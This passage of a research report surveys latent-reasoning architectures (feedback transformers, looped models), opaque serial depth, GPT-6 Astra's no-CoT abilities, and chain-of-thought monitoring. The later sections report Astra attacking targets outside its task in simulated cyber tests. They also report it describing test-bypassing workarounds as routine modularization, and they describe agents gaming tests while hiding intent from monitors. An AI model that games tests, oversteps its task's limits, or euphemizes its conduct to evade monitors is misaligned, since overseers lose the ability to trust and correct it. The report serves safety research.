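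Both counts are correct. The total amount of sequential computation stays the same, but much more of it can now happen without appearing in the text. Opaque depth is only the upper limit on this hidden computation, and a model might do very little of it. Wang and colleagues still list harder monitoring as a drawback of their design, and suggest developing tools that read the hidden states directly.

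### A few passes instead of thousands

Feedback rules out ordinary parallel teacher forcing because the inputs are no longer all known in advance. The input at position 100 includes the top-layer state from position 99, which depends on the state from position 98, and so on back to the start. Wang and colleagues trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so computing the states exactly would take 8,192 sequential steps instead of the one parallel pass an ordinary model needs. Coconut had only six thoughts, so computing its states in sequence was practical.

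Their solution is to approximate the states with a few passes, each of which processes all the positions at once:

1. In the first pass, every position receives its plain token embedding, as in ordinary training.
2. In the second pass, every position receives its token combined with the top-layer state that the previous position produced in the first pass.
3. A third pass does the same with the states from the second, and so on.

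In the second pass, position 4, for example, receives the state of position 3, which was computed without feedback and so contains nothing fed back from position 2. The third pass adds the feedback from position 2, and the fourth adds the feedback from position 1, which makes the input to position 4 exact. In general, k passes give exact results for the first k positions and train the feedback over k − 1 steps at later positions.

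The training objective is the error of the first pass plus the average error of the later ones. It includes the first pass because the finished model can still process its prompt that way. Gradients run back through all the passes, so the early passes learn to produce states useful to the later ones. When Wang and colleagues blocked these gradients, feedback helped much less.

Extra passes slow training. On eight GPUs, a training step took 0.36 seconds with one pass, 0.75 with two and 1.13 with three. Wang and colleagues therefore trained normally for the first 75% of most runs and then added the extra passes, so a run can also start from an ordinary, partly trained model. This schedule trades some loss for speed, since in a small test on 10 billion tokens, longer multi-pass stages gave lower loss.

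Another mismatch occurs at the end of the prompt, where the model's inputs change from plain embeddings to combined ones. To prepare the model for this change, the software leaves a stretch of random length at the start of each training text without feedback, even in the later passes.

### Keeping the feedback stable

Three passes train the feedback over only two steps, but a finished model may write hundreds of tokens. Since nothing rounds the hidden state, a small error could grow at every step. Wang and colleagues tested for this by running far more passes over a text than they used in training. If the feedback is stable, the loss should stop changing.

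Two versions of a one-billion-parameter model were trained on 200 billion tokens. The first used one pass for 75% of its training batches and two for the rest. It did well with two passes, but with more, its loss and hidden states became unstable. The second used three passes for 3% of its batches and two for 22%. Its loss stayed flat through 30 passes, and it was still stable after 1,000.

Training produced a model in which errors die away, which is evidence that continuous feedback doesn't need rounding to keep them from building up. The little noise that Wang and colleagues added to the hidden state during training doesn't seem to explain this, because removing it in a small test left the stability unchanged and made the loss slightly worse. They suspect that keeping the token helps, since its embedding is the same in every pass and only the hidden state varies. If so, the discrete choice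 still helps to steady the model, though less directly than rounding its state would.

However, the schedule that worked at 200 billion tokens became unstable at 400 billion. Giving the last 3% of batches four passes instead of three fixed it, and so did using three passes for the whole last quarter. Wang and colleagues found these schedules by trial and error and don't know why three passes are usually enough.

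### Gains at equal data and at equal compute

The table shows results after instruction tuning. Compute is the number of tokens that ordinary training could have processed with the same amount of computation. GSM8K and MATH-500 scores are for a single attempt, while on the programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts works.

| Model | Tokens | Compute | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
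|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200B | 200B | 62.9 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 38.6 |
| Feedback on | 200B | 256B | 67.9 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 39.8 |
| Standard | 400B | 400B | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| Feedback trained but switched off | 400B | 600B | 68.1 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 |
| Feedback on | 400B | 600B | 70.7 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 41.4 |
| Feedback on, prompt read twice | 400B | 600B | 73.1 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 42.3 |
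| Standard | 1,000B | 1,000B | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 41.9 |

With both models trained on 400 billion tokens, the feedback adds 1.1 to 2.6 points, or 2.1 to 4.7 if the model reads the prompt twice. Nearly all of this gain disappears when the feedback is switched off, so it comes from using the hidden states and not just from the extra training. At 200 billion tokens, however, some of the gain remains on three of the four tests with the feedback off.

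Equal compute is harder to judge, because there is no standard model trained on 600 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues say that the feedback models match or approach standard ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. Since the larger run also used 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary training, the method would perform about as well as standard training for the same compute. The results in the table are somewhat more favorable. The smaller feedback model is within a point of the 400-billion-token standard model on every test, with 36% less pretraining compute. But it also had three passes throughout the 18 billion tokens of later training, where the standard models had one. Many of the gaps are also small for tests of this size. With 500 problems, for example, a MATH-500 score has a standard error of about two points.

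Feedback did not consistently help on MATH-500 before instruction tuning, and after tuning it made little difference to instruction following or creative writing.

Wang and colleagues also expected the model to write less, since it could keep intermediate results in its hidden state. When asked for the last nonzero digit of 137/500, the model wrote out a long division in ordinary mode but gave 0.274 at once in feedback mode. Such cases are not typical. Before instruction tuning, the median answer shrank from 486 to 467 tokens on MATH-500 and from 231 to 224 on GSM8K, but grew from 96 to 108 on HumanEval. Answers shortened less after instruction tuning, possibly because the model was then copying solutions that spell everything out.

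On one graphics processor, the feedback slowed text generation only from 214 to 209 tokens per second.

### A replication with smaller gains

In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the design again as a baseline for their own. Their mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a small part of the network for each token, had 1.6 to 4.0 billion parameters, of which 61 to 162 million were active. The last quarter of training used two passes.

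The full-bandwidth design lowered the loss by 0.013 to 0.014 nats per token at all three sizes, so it gave the correct next token about 1.3% more probability on average. At the smallest size, the gain equalled that from training a standard model on 1.18 times as many tokens, but the design used about 1.25 times the training compute. The replication therefore confirms a gain at equal data but suggests a slight loss at equal compute. The method would then make most sense for a developer short of training text.

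The largest model's average accuracy on 13 tests that required generated answers rose from 37.45% to 38.50% when it read the prompt twice, but only to 37.48% when it read the prompt once. This looks worse than the original results, but Xiong and colleagues left out the random feedback-free stretches that prepare a model for the end of an ordinary prompt, because including them raised the loss by 0.010 nats and cancelled most of the improvement from feedback. Their models also stayed stable after training with only two passes. The loss rose by 0.0012 nats after the second pass and then settled, so the divergence that Wang and colleagues observed isn't inevitable, at least in shorter training runs.

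Xiong and colleagues also found that the best source of feedback is a layer below the top. In a simpler design that adds one state to the next input, the best source was the seventh of eight blocks in one model and the eighth of ten in another. The top layer's state is specialised for predicting the next token, which the next position receives anyway. Their own method lets each part of the network read from its own level and all the levels above it at the previous position. It lowered the loss by 0.022 to 0.024 nats. At the smallest size, this matched training on 1.38 times as many tokens, which more than makes up for the extra passes. However, they say a developer free to train a larger model could get comparable results by spending the extra compute on that.

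### Adding feedback to a finished model

Ziyang Cai, who worked on the full-bandwidth transformer, later tried to add feedback to an already trained model. In *The Temporal Residual*, Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) could not make the full-bandwidth design work for this. In all five settings they tried, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model had a higher loss with the feedback than without it. They trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, far fewer than the original used.

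Their alternative gives each token a second stream of numbers beside the usual one. Every part of the network writes to both streams and reads a weighted sum of them, and the second stream carries over to the next token. Its weight starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before and gradually learns to use what it carries over. After training, the middle layers use the second stream most and the top third hardly writes to it, which is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' finding about the top layer.

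After five billion tokens of fine-tuning, the new model scored 69.9% on AIME 2024 and 60.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for a standard model trained on the same text. Its solutions were also 9% to 16% shorter. Fine-tuning the new model took about 2.9 times as much compute per token, but it still did better on competition problems when given less total compute. With 0.5 billion tokens of fine-tuning, it scored 3.6 points higher than a standard model with 2 billion, which had used 1.4 times as much compute. In the same comparison, the two were level on five easier or broader benchmarks.

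Cai and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about results based on loss. Of eight ways of training the second stream, the one with two passes had the lowest loss but was no better than the standard model at generating text. A model trained with two passes can learn to work well with exactly two, whereas generation behaves like the limit of many passes. The best recipe used six passes, with gradients through only the last two, and its loss barely changed as more passes were added.

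One of their experiments shows that the hidden path can carry real reasoning. They trained a model with 25% to 90% of each written solution replaced by meaningless filler tokens, then had it answer GSM8K problems without writing any reasoning. It got 21% right with no fillers and 40% after 1,024 fillers. Setting the carried state to zero during the fillers reduced accuracy to 20%, and a standard model trained the same way gained nothing from the fillers. So the contents of the vectors matter here, unlike in several tests of Coconut. But 40% is far below the 95% that the ordinarily trained version scores when it writes out its reasoning, and models trained without fillers didn't benefit from them.

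### Reinforcement learning and larger models

With feedback, the token probabilities needed for reinforcement learning depend on the hidden state at the previous position, and therefore on all the positions before it. Wang and colleagues proposed two shortcuts but tested neither in training. The hidden states could be stored while the model writes and reused later, or approximated with a few parallel passes. On four solutions to maths problems, three passes gave the same most likely next token as the exact computation at 99.88% of positions.

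Cai and colleagues tried both shortcuts on their own design. With three parallel passes, training went well for 100 steps and then collapsed. Accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 76% to 13% within another 50 steps. With stored states, a method from Max Yu and Zheyang Xiong's November 2026 blog post about the full-bandwidth transformer, training remained stable for all 200 steps. An approximation can apparently be accurate enough for reprocessing a text but not for training on it. But stored states are exact only if the model hasn't changed since it wrote the text. Many training systems save time by letting the model write solutions while its parameters are still being updated, which would make the stored states slightly out of date.

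Reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap. On three sets of competition problems, the model with carried states led the standard one by 7.5 points before the 200 steps of training and by 4.2 points afterwards. It is unknown whether the lead would survive a much longer run, and none of these papers reports reinforcement learning results for the full-bandwidth design itself.

The effect of scale is just as uncertain. Wang and colleagues tested nothing above one billion parameters, and the largest models in the two later papers have about four billion. Wang and colleagues expect larger models to gain more because a deeper stack has more to feed back. The replication doesn't support this so far. Its improvement in loss stayed about the same when the models grew from 8 to 12 blocks, but that is a very small range for predicting the effect in a model with a hundred layers.

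## Looped transformers and GPT-6 Astra

*Looped transformers* run the same layers several times before emitting each token. Unlike Coconut or the full-bandwidth transformer, they normally pass only the sampled token from the top of the stack back to the bottom for the next step. The model can therefore do more hidden computation between tokens and still write a chain of thought.

Looping has also come closer to commercial use than any other method in this report. Several companies have released open models that loop, and in September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops too.

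### Running the layers again

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, explains looping using Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. The model passes each token's vectors through its 22 layers, then feeds the result back into layer 1 for a second pass. It stores half as many layers as an ordinary 44-layer model but needs about the same amount of computation and the same size key-value cache.

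The second pass gives early layers another way to use a result from later layers. In the earlier example of 7 × 8 + 5, an ordinary model that works out the 56 in layer 19 has to write "56" before it can use it in layer 3, while a model like Nanbeige can use it there on the next pass, before it writes anything. How often this can happen per token depends on which layers a model repeats, how many times and in what order. The table shows four designs.

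| Model | Parameters | Layers stored | Loops | Layer runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5B | 8 | 32, middle four layers only | 132 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 1.4B | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Loopie-20B | 20B (2B active) | 27 | 2 | 54 |

### Huginn and Ouro

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn in three parts. Two layers (P) turn the text into a hidden state, four layers (R) loop, and two layers (C) turn the result into a prediction:

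e = P(text)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

prediction = C(s_r)

The first state, s₀, is random noise. The looping layers receive e on every pass, which keeps the repeated computation tied to the text and helps stabilize it. Training varied the number of loops, r, at random, with an average of about 32, so that the finished model would work with different numbers of loops.

After training on 800 billion tokens, Huginn solved 35% to 42% of GSM8K problems with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the software read its answers, and none with one loop. It wrote out its reasoning in both cases, so here the loops supported the chain of thought instead of replacing it. The number of useful loops depended on the prompt. On a set of school science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops if the prompt contained no worked examples, but only after about 32 if it contained 25 or more.

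Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of Huginn that passed through the middle layers only once. After training on 180 billion tokens, the single-pass version solved about 2% of GSM8K problems and Huginn solved 9% to 10%. But Huginn runs 132 layers per token and the single-pass version runs eight, so the comparison mostly shows that more computation helps. The researchers estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. OLMo-2, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text, solved over 60% of the problems.

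*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, which loops its whole stack of layers and was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The researchers started with eight loops but cut them to four when training became unstable. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did about as well as Qwen3-4B, a non-looped model almost three times its size. Ouro scored higher on GSM8K (78.9% against 72.9%) and lower on MMLU (67.4% against 73.2%). The 2.6-billion-parameter model kept up with Qwen3-8B on most tests, but after fine-tuning for reasoning it solved 50.3% of AIME 2025 problems, against 66.7% for Qwen3-8B.

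The Ouro and Qwen models also learned from different data. Ouro's last stage of pretraining included many questions with written solutions, which may explain some of its lead in maths. A better-controlled test in the same paper used small models and nested arithmetic expressions, such as (a × b) + c. The models had to give the remainder after dividing the result by 23, without writing any steps. On expressions with 24 operations, the longest in the test, a 12-layer model got 34.8% right. A three-layer model looped four times, which does the same amount of computation with a quarter of the layers, got 92.2%.

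Looping didn't help models store facts. When Zhu and colleagues had small models memorise invented biographies, looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits per parameter. This fits Ouro's benchmark scores, where the gains are larger in reasoning than in knowledge.

### Loops against parameters at equal compute

Looping a model N times multiplies its training computation by about N, so a fair comparison would be with an ordinary model that has about N times the parameters. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that by this standard, Ouro 2.6B should be compared with a model of 10.4 billion parameters and Huginn with one of 112 billion. They add that the larger ordinary model has usually performed better in such comparisons.

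*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) measured the disadvantage of looping. Running one block of layers r times was worth about as much as having r^0.46 separate blocks. Two passes were therefore worth 1.38 blocks and four passes 1.89, although they take as much computation as two and four blocks. With that training recipe, looped models performed worse than unlooped models given the same compute.

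*SMELT* (2026), from ByteDance and others, argues that the looped models in that comparison may have lost because they also had fewer parameters and so could store less. Mixture-of-experts models can avoid this problem because each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Developers can therefore add parameters with little extra computation. In one example, the looped model ran the middle six of its 12 layers twice. To offset the extra computation, the researchers narrowed the hidden state from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. They then replaced the lost parameters by raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. They also adjusted the attention heads to keep the cache about the same size.

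With all three budgets closely matched, looped models outperformed the others at every scale up to 54 billion parameters. They reached the same loss with 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation, and looping helped most on code. The looped models were also deeper and narrower, so their shape might account for part of the gain. Still, this is the best evidence so far that looping is worth its computation.

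Loopie gets its advantage differently, by running each layer twice in a row before moving to the next. Storing fewer layers frees memory during training. Gao and colleagues used that memory to process larger batches, which made the hardware more efficient, and used the time saved to train a bigger model. Loopie-20B overtook an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. Each training step took the same time for both models, but Loopie did about 1.4 times as much computation. The result therefore matters to a developer who pays for hardware by the hour, but it is weaker evidence on whether looping makes better use of a given amount of computation.

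Both teams chose two loops. *SMELT* found that two worked better than three or four, and Gao and colleagues found that the benefit of adding more loops shrank quickly. More loops may suit reasoning in particular. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared a looped model with an ordinary one about twice its size, both trained with the same amount of computation. With four or five loops, the looped model matched the larger one on two reasoning benchmarks but trailed it overall and needed more computation to run.

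### Measuring hidden depth

Loops lengthen the hidden part of the computation. The number of layers is a poor measure of that length, because designers can divide a network into layers in different ways. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore treats the whole computation as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and marks the points that people can read, such as tokens. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path between two readable points that doesn't pass through another one.

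Many circuits can compute the same function, so the formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size. The size limit rules out a gigantic table of every possible input and output, which would be very shallow. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real network, so published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 for the version with one billion parameters and 11,662, only 2.6 times as much, for the one with 27 billion.

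Redwood Research uses slightly different basic operations, so its figures aren't comparable with these. It also has a more specific rule for what counts as readable. The model must have learned its tokens from pretraining on material that people can understand, and developers must not have added new symbols or changed the model so that its tokens stand for some other kind of data. Abstract-CoT's invented symbols are discrete but fail this test, as do soft tokens. Ordinary words pass even if reinforcement learning has turned the text into gibberish. The rule lets researchers calculate the depth before training a model, but the result can't show whether the model's text will be informative.

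For a standard transformer with L layers, a hidden state of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Redwood Research gives

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The logarithms come from addition. Summing n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds, and the work in a layer consists mostly of such sums. Three run over the width d, one over the width of an attention head (usually 128), one over the feed-forward layer (usually 4d), and one over the S tokens. Eight further operations bring the total per layer to

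3⌈log₂ d⌉ + 7 + (⌈log₂ d⌉ + 2) + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 8

which simplifies to the expression above.

Suppose a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 (2¹³) processes a text of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷). Each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160. The table shows how various changes affect this depth.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, one pass | 5,160 |
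| The same with twice the width | 5,400 |
| 30 layers, looped twice | 5,160 |
| 60 layers, looped twice | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, 100 Coconut-style latent steps | 516,000 |

Making the model wider barely lengthens its unreadable chain of computation. Looping lengthens the chain only by the layer runs it adds, so a 30-layer model looped twice is as deep as an ordinary 60-layer model. Writing more text within the 131,072-token limit doesn't lengthen the chain, because every token is a readable point, but each latent step adds a full pass. Redwood Research puts the figure at 17,000 or below for every open model that reasons in text.

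The figure for the looped model assumes that each loop has its own cache, but developers have a reason to drop the separate caches: they take up memory. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro can generate text with only the keys and values from its fourth loop, which cuts the cache to a quarter and lowers the GSM8K score by less than 0.1 points. But the first loop at each new token then reads vectors that have already been through three loops at the previous token. Hidden results can therefore pass from late loops to early ones across the whole text, so the opaque depth grows with every token. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting Huginn's loops from the previous token's final state instead of noise, which has the same effect.

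Researchers have not agreed on the depth at which hidden reasoning becomes a concern. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* collects opposing views from two safety researchers, Fabien Roger and Geoffrey Irving. Roger suggested a limit of 100,000 serial operations. By his coarser count, GPT-3 uses about 400 per pass, so it could loop 250 times before reaching the limit. Irving reports that experts on circuit complexity have told him a depth limit rules out little unless it is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds means almost nothing. His objection applies to ordinary transformers as well as looped ones.

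### What is known about Astra's design

The Information published its report about two days before OpenAI released Astra. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the report described a method similar to Huginn's and said that OpenAI was limiting the method's use to keep the chain of thought legible.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the "depth of the computation graph" of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He neither confirmed nor denied looping. Raschka thinks looping is very likely, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. In November 2026, Redwood Research still described Astra's looping as reported, not confirmed.

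If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from the last row of the table above, and the change is at most like going from 60 layers to 120. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, and GPT-4 may be the wrong model to compare Astra with. Redwood Research considers it plausible that the models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. The forum post offers a guess of three or four loops for Astra.

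Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, asked whether OpenAI might have set the number of loops low for now and could easily increase it. Results from open models suggest that this depends on how the model was trained. Huginn, which was trained with widely varying numbers of loops, still works with 64. Ouro, which was trained with four, gets worse with more. Its 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version solved 70% of AIME 2024 problems with three loops, 65% with four and 39% with eight. If OpenAI trained Astra with a small, fixed number of loops, increasing the number would probably require further training.

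A future model could be built with more loops from the start. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a recipe for this and tests ten-layer models with up to six loops. But so far the number of loops has fallen, from 32 in Huginn in early 2025 to four in Ouro later that year and two in Loopie in 2026.

### Answering without written steps

Outsiders can't inspect Astra's layers, but they can test how much it can do without writing out its reasoning. Researchers measure this with the *no-CoT time horizon*. They give the model many tasks to solve without written reasoning, estimate how long each would take a person, and fit a curve of success rate against that time. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a three-minute horizon solves about half of the tasks that take people three minutes.

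An earlier study, *Think Fast* (2026), estimated GPT-5.5's no-CoT time horizon at 3.0 minutes (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 62 minutes). Its median forecast was that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on the same tasks in September 2026 and gives a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes, with a likely range of eight minutes to an hour. It also cites a 30-minute estimate from the UK AI Security Institute, based on maths alone.

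These figures depend heavily on assumptions because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the others had too few long tasks to show the task length at which its success rate falls to half. The raw fit gave 2.5 hours, with an interval that had no useful upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. Changing the number of imaginary benchmarks and the length of their tasks gave medians from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varied gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it removes the tests where Astra did best.

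The raw scores don't depend on any of this:

| Benchmark, no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

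Astra had a different prompt, which told it to answer immediately, and it had one attempt per question, while GPT-5.5 had eight. These differences are too small to explain a rise from 1% to 55%. The improvement is uneven, since Astra can follow a chain of ten lookups without an error but still fails most sudokus.

Rohan Subramani found the 30-minute estimate hard to believe for a model no more than twice as deep as GPT-4, and so ran a smaller test. Subramani suspected that Astra had seen the test problems in training, so the new test uses original questions that require several facts in a row. Answering one of them means finding the inventor a certain city's airport is named after, counting the letters in the inventor's surname, and naming the element with that atomic number. Versions of the question differ in how directly they describe the city. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol,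 OpenAI's previous leading model.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20 | 0 |

Each extra fact lowers Astra's accuracy, as we would expect if it works through the facts in order and sometimes can't finish. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions, with 540 attempts per model in total. When some of the facts are fairly obscure, Subramani estimates that Astra can do four or five steps and Sol two or three. The test is informal, with no error bars and only 20 to 50 attempts per question.

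It also shows why "30 minutes" is easy to misread. Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer even the hardest of these questions in under two minutes, but Astra usually gets the hardest ones wrong. A time horizon averages over very different skills. A person may spend much of their time on a maths problem doing calculations that a network can do in parallel, but little of the work in following a short chain of facts can be done that way.

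### Looping or general capability

Subramani leans towards looping as the explanation. Suppose a network stores the name of Belgrade's airport in layer 10 but identifies the city as Belgrade only in layer 15. An ordinary network has by then passed the layer it needs, unless it has stored a second copy of the fact higher up. A looped network reaches layer 10 again on the next pass, carrying its whole hidden state instead of one word. Looping could therefore help more with chains of facts than the same number of ordinary layers would. Ouro's results also suggest this, since its loops improved the use of facts but not their storage.

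By a rough calculation, a modest increase in depth could explain Astra's no-CoT horizon. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a finding from open models that this horizon doubles each time the number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3. By that rule, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about 6.2, taking GPT-5.5's three minutes to about 19, which is close to the estimate for Astra. The agreement is partly luck. According to the post, other differences between the models may have affected the finding, and extra loops probably add less than extra layers. No one outside OpenAI knows how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.5.

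The other explanation is that Astra is a better model, and better models need fewer written steps. Raschka argues that this pattern existed long before anyone reported looping. For example, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar scores. He thinks Astra's strength comes mainly from better training and data, though looping may have helped a little. According to Subramani, OpenAI also attributes the change to greater intelligence, not recurrence.

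Some of the scores support this. Astra gained 25 points on GPQA, which depends heavily on knowledge, and looping doesn't add knowledge. It gained only six on sudoku, where more serial computation ought to help, although the puzzles may need far more steps than doubling the depth would provide. Astra also scored 12 points higher on competition maths when the researchers put the numbers from 1 to 500 after the question. Like filler dots, these numbers add no serial depth, so depth isn't the only thing that limits its hidden computation.

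Subramani replies that "more intelligent" doesn't explain how a network fits more steps into a single pass. That objection is fair, but training can also provide a mechanism, since a network can learn to store facts in more than one layer or to combine two familiar steps into one. The two explanations are also compatible, because looping is one way to build a more capable model. The results on chains of facts are what we would expect if extra depth or looping contributed, but the published tests can't separate that effect from everything else that changed between Sol and Astra. Running Astra with fewer loops, if it has them, would do much to settle the question, but only OpenAI can run that test.

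## How well reasoning can be monitored in text and in latent form

Astra still writes a chain of thought, whatever it does inside its layers, and OpenAI uses other models as *monitors* to check that text for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug and instead makes the program return whatever the test expects. The finished code may look like an honest mistake. But the agent may have written beforehand that the bug was too hard and that it would aim to pass the test instead, and a monitor that reads this can flag it.

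*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. It depends on the model, the monitor and what the monitor can read. A model that reasons in vectors could therefore be monitorable too, if a monitor can read the vectors.

### The argument for reading the chain of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever among others, calls the method promising but possibly fragile. The case for it rests on two premises:

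1. A hard task takes more steps in sequence than a model can do in one pass through its layers, so the model has to write some of its reasoning as tokens.
2. The model learned its tokens from text that people wrote, so it uses them with roughly their human meanings.

If both are right, someone who reads the chain of thought learns something true about how the model reached its answer. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, adds in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that this depends on training. He explains that OpenAI rewards the results of reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its early reasoning model o1-preview from users mainly for this reason, since text that users see eventually comes under pressure to look good.

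This conclusion is limited, since Pachocki accepts that a model may have bad tendencies that it can act on without writing anything. A chain of thought can also have three distinct properties. It is *readable* if a person or a monitor can understand it, *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and *sufficient for monitoring* if it lets a monitor predict the behaviour that matters.

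Suppose a model sees a leaked answer, 42, and writes a derivation of 42 that played no part in its choice. The text is readable but unfaithful. A monitor may still catch the model if the derivation contains an unjustified step that makes sense only for someone who already knew the answer, so unfaithful text can be sufficient for monitoring. Even a fully faithful calculation can be insufficient, because it may contain nothing about why the model then deleted a file.

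OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an example of reasoning text that is readable but hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was a simulation, but AISI couldn't tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks.

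### When a model has to write things down

Researchers can test the first premise by adding a hint to a question and varying how much work the hint takes to use. A simple hint states an answer outright, while a harder one hides it behind a calculation. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* (Dhoot) reports that eleven models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but wrote out the reasoning when a hint needed real computation, replicating an earlier result by Emmons and colleagues. So the premise holds only when the work is hard enough, as expected from a limit on serial depth.

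But as models improve, a task has to be harder before they need to write out their reasoning. Astra's no-CoT time horizon suggests that it can solve problems without writing out the working, where earlier models needed a page of it. The architecture also matters, because a full-bandwidth transformer can carry information from each token to the next without putting it into text, so no task, however long, forces it to reason in words.

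*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, raises another objection. A task may require written reasoning even though the part an overseer cares about does not. The coding agent may have to write out twenty steps of debugging, yet decide in a single pass to target the test. The commentary concludes that the risk extends well beyond tasks a model can do without writing anything out. I read the first premise as a claim about the amount of text, not its content.

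### Whether the words keep their meanings

Reinforcement learning rewards any text that leads to a right answer, whether or not a person can follow it. Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (October 2025) examined whether the reasoning of 14 models was legible. Many of them produced passages that neither people nor monitoring models could understand, then returned to clear prose for the answer. Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to answer from the legible parts alone, so the illegible text apparently helped. But when Jose sampled the same questions repeatedly, the less legible attempts were no more accurate than the others, so some of the illegible text may be left over from training.

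A less obvious kind of drift leaves every word readable. OpenAI tests its models on coding tasks that have no honest solution. On these, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described a similar workaround as normal code modularization. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, but says it is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning. For an overseer, the euphemism is arguably worse than gibberish, because it is harder to recognize as a sign that something is wrong.

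### Measuring what a monitor can learn

The December 2025 study tried to measure sufficiency directly. Its 13 evaluations, in 24 environments, are of three types:

- *Intervention* tests change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- *Process* tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts have listed, and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
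- *Outcome-property* tests check whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on these tests, calls the score g-mean². It is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

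A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms when cheating is rare. If one run in a thousand involves cheating, the monitor that scored 0.72 raises about 125 false alarms for every real case it catches.

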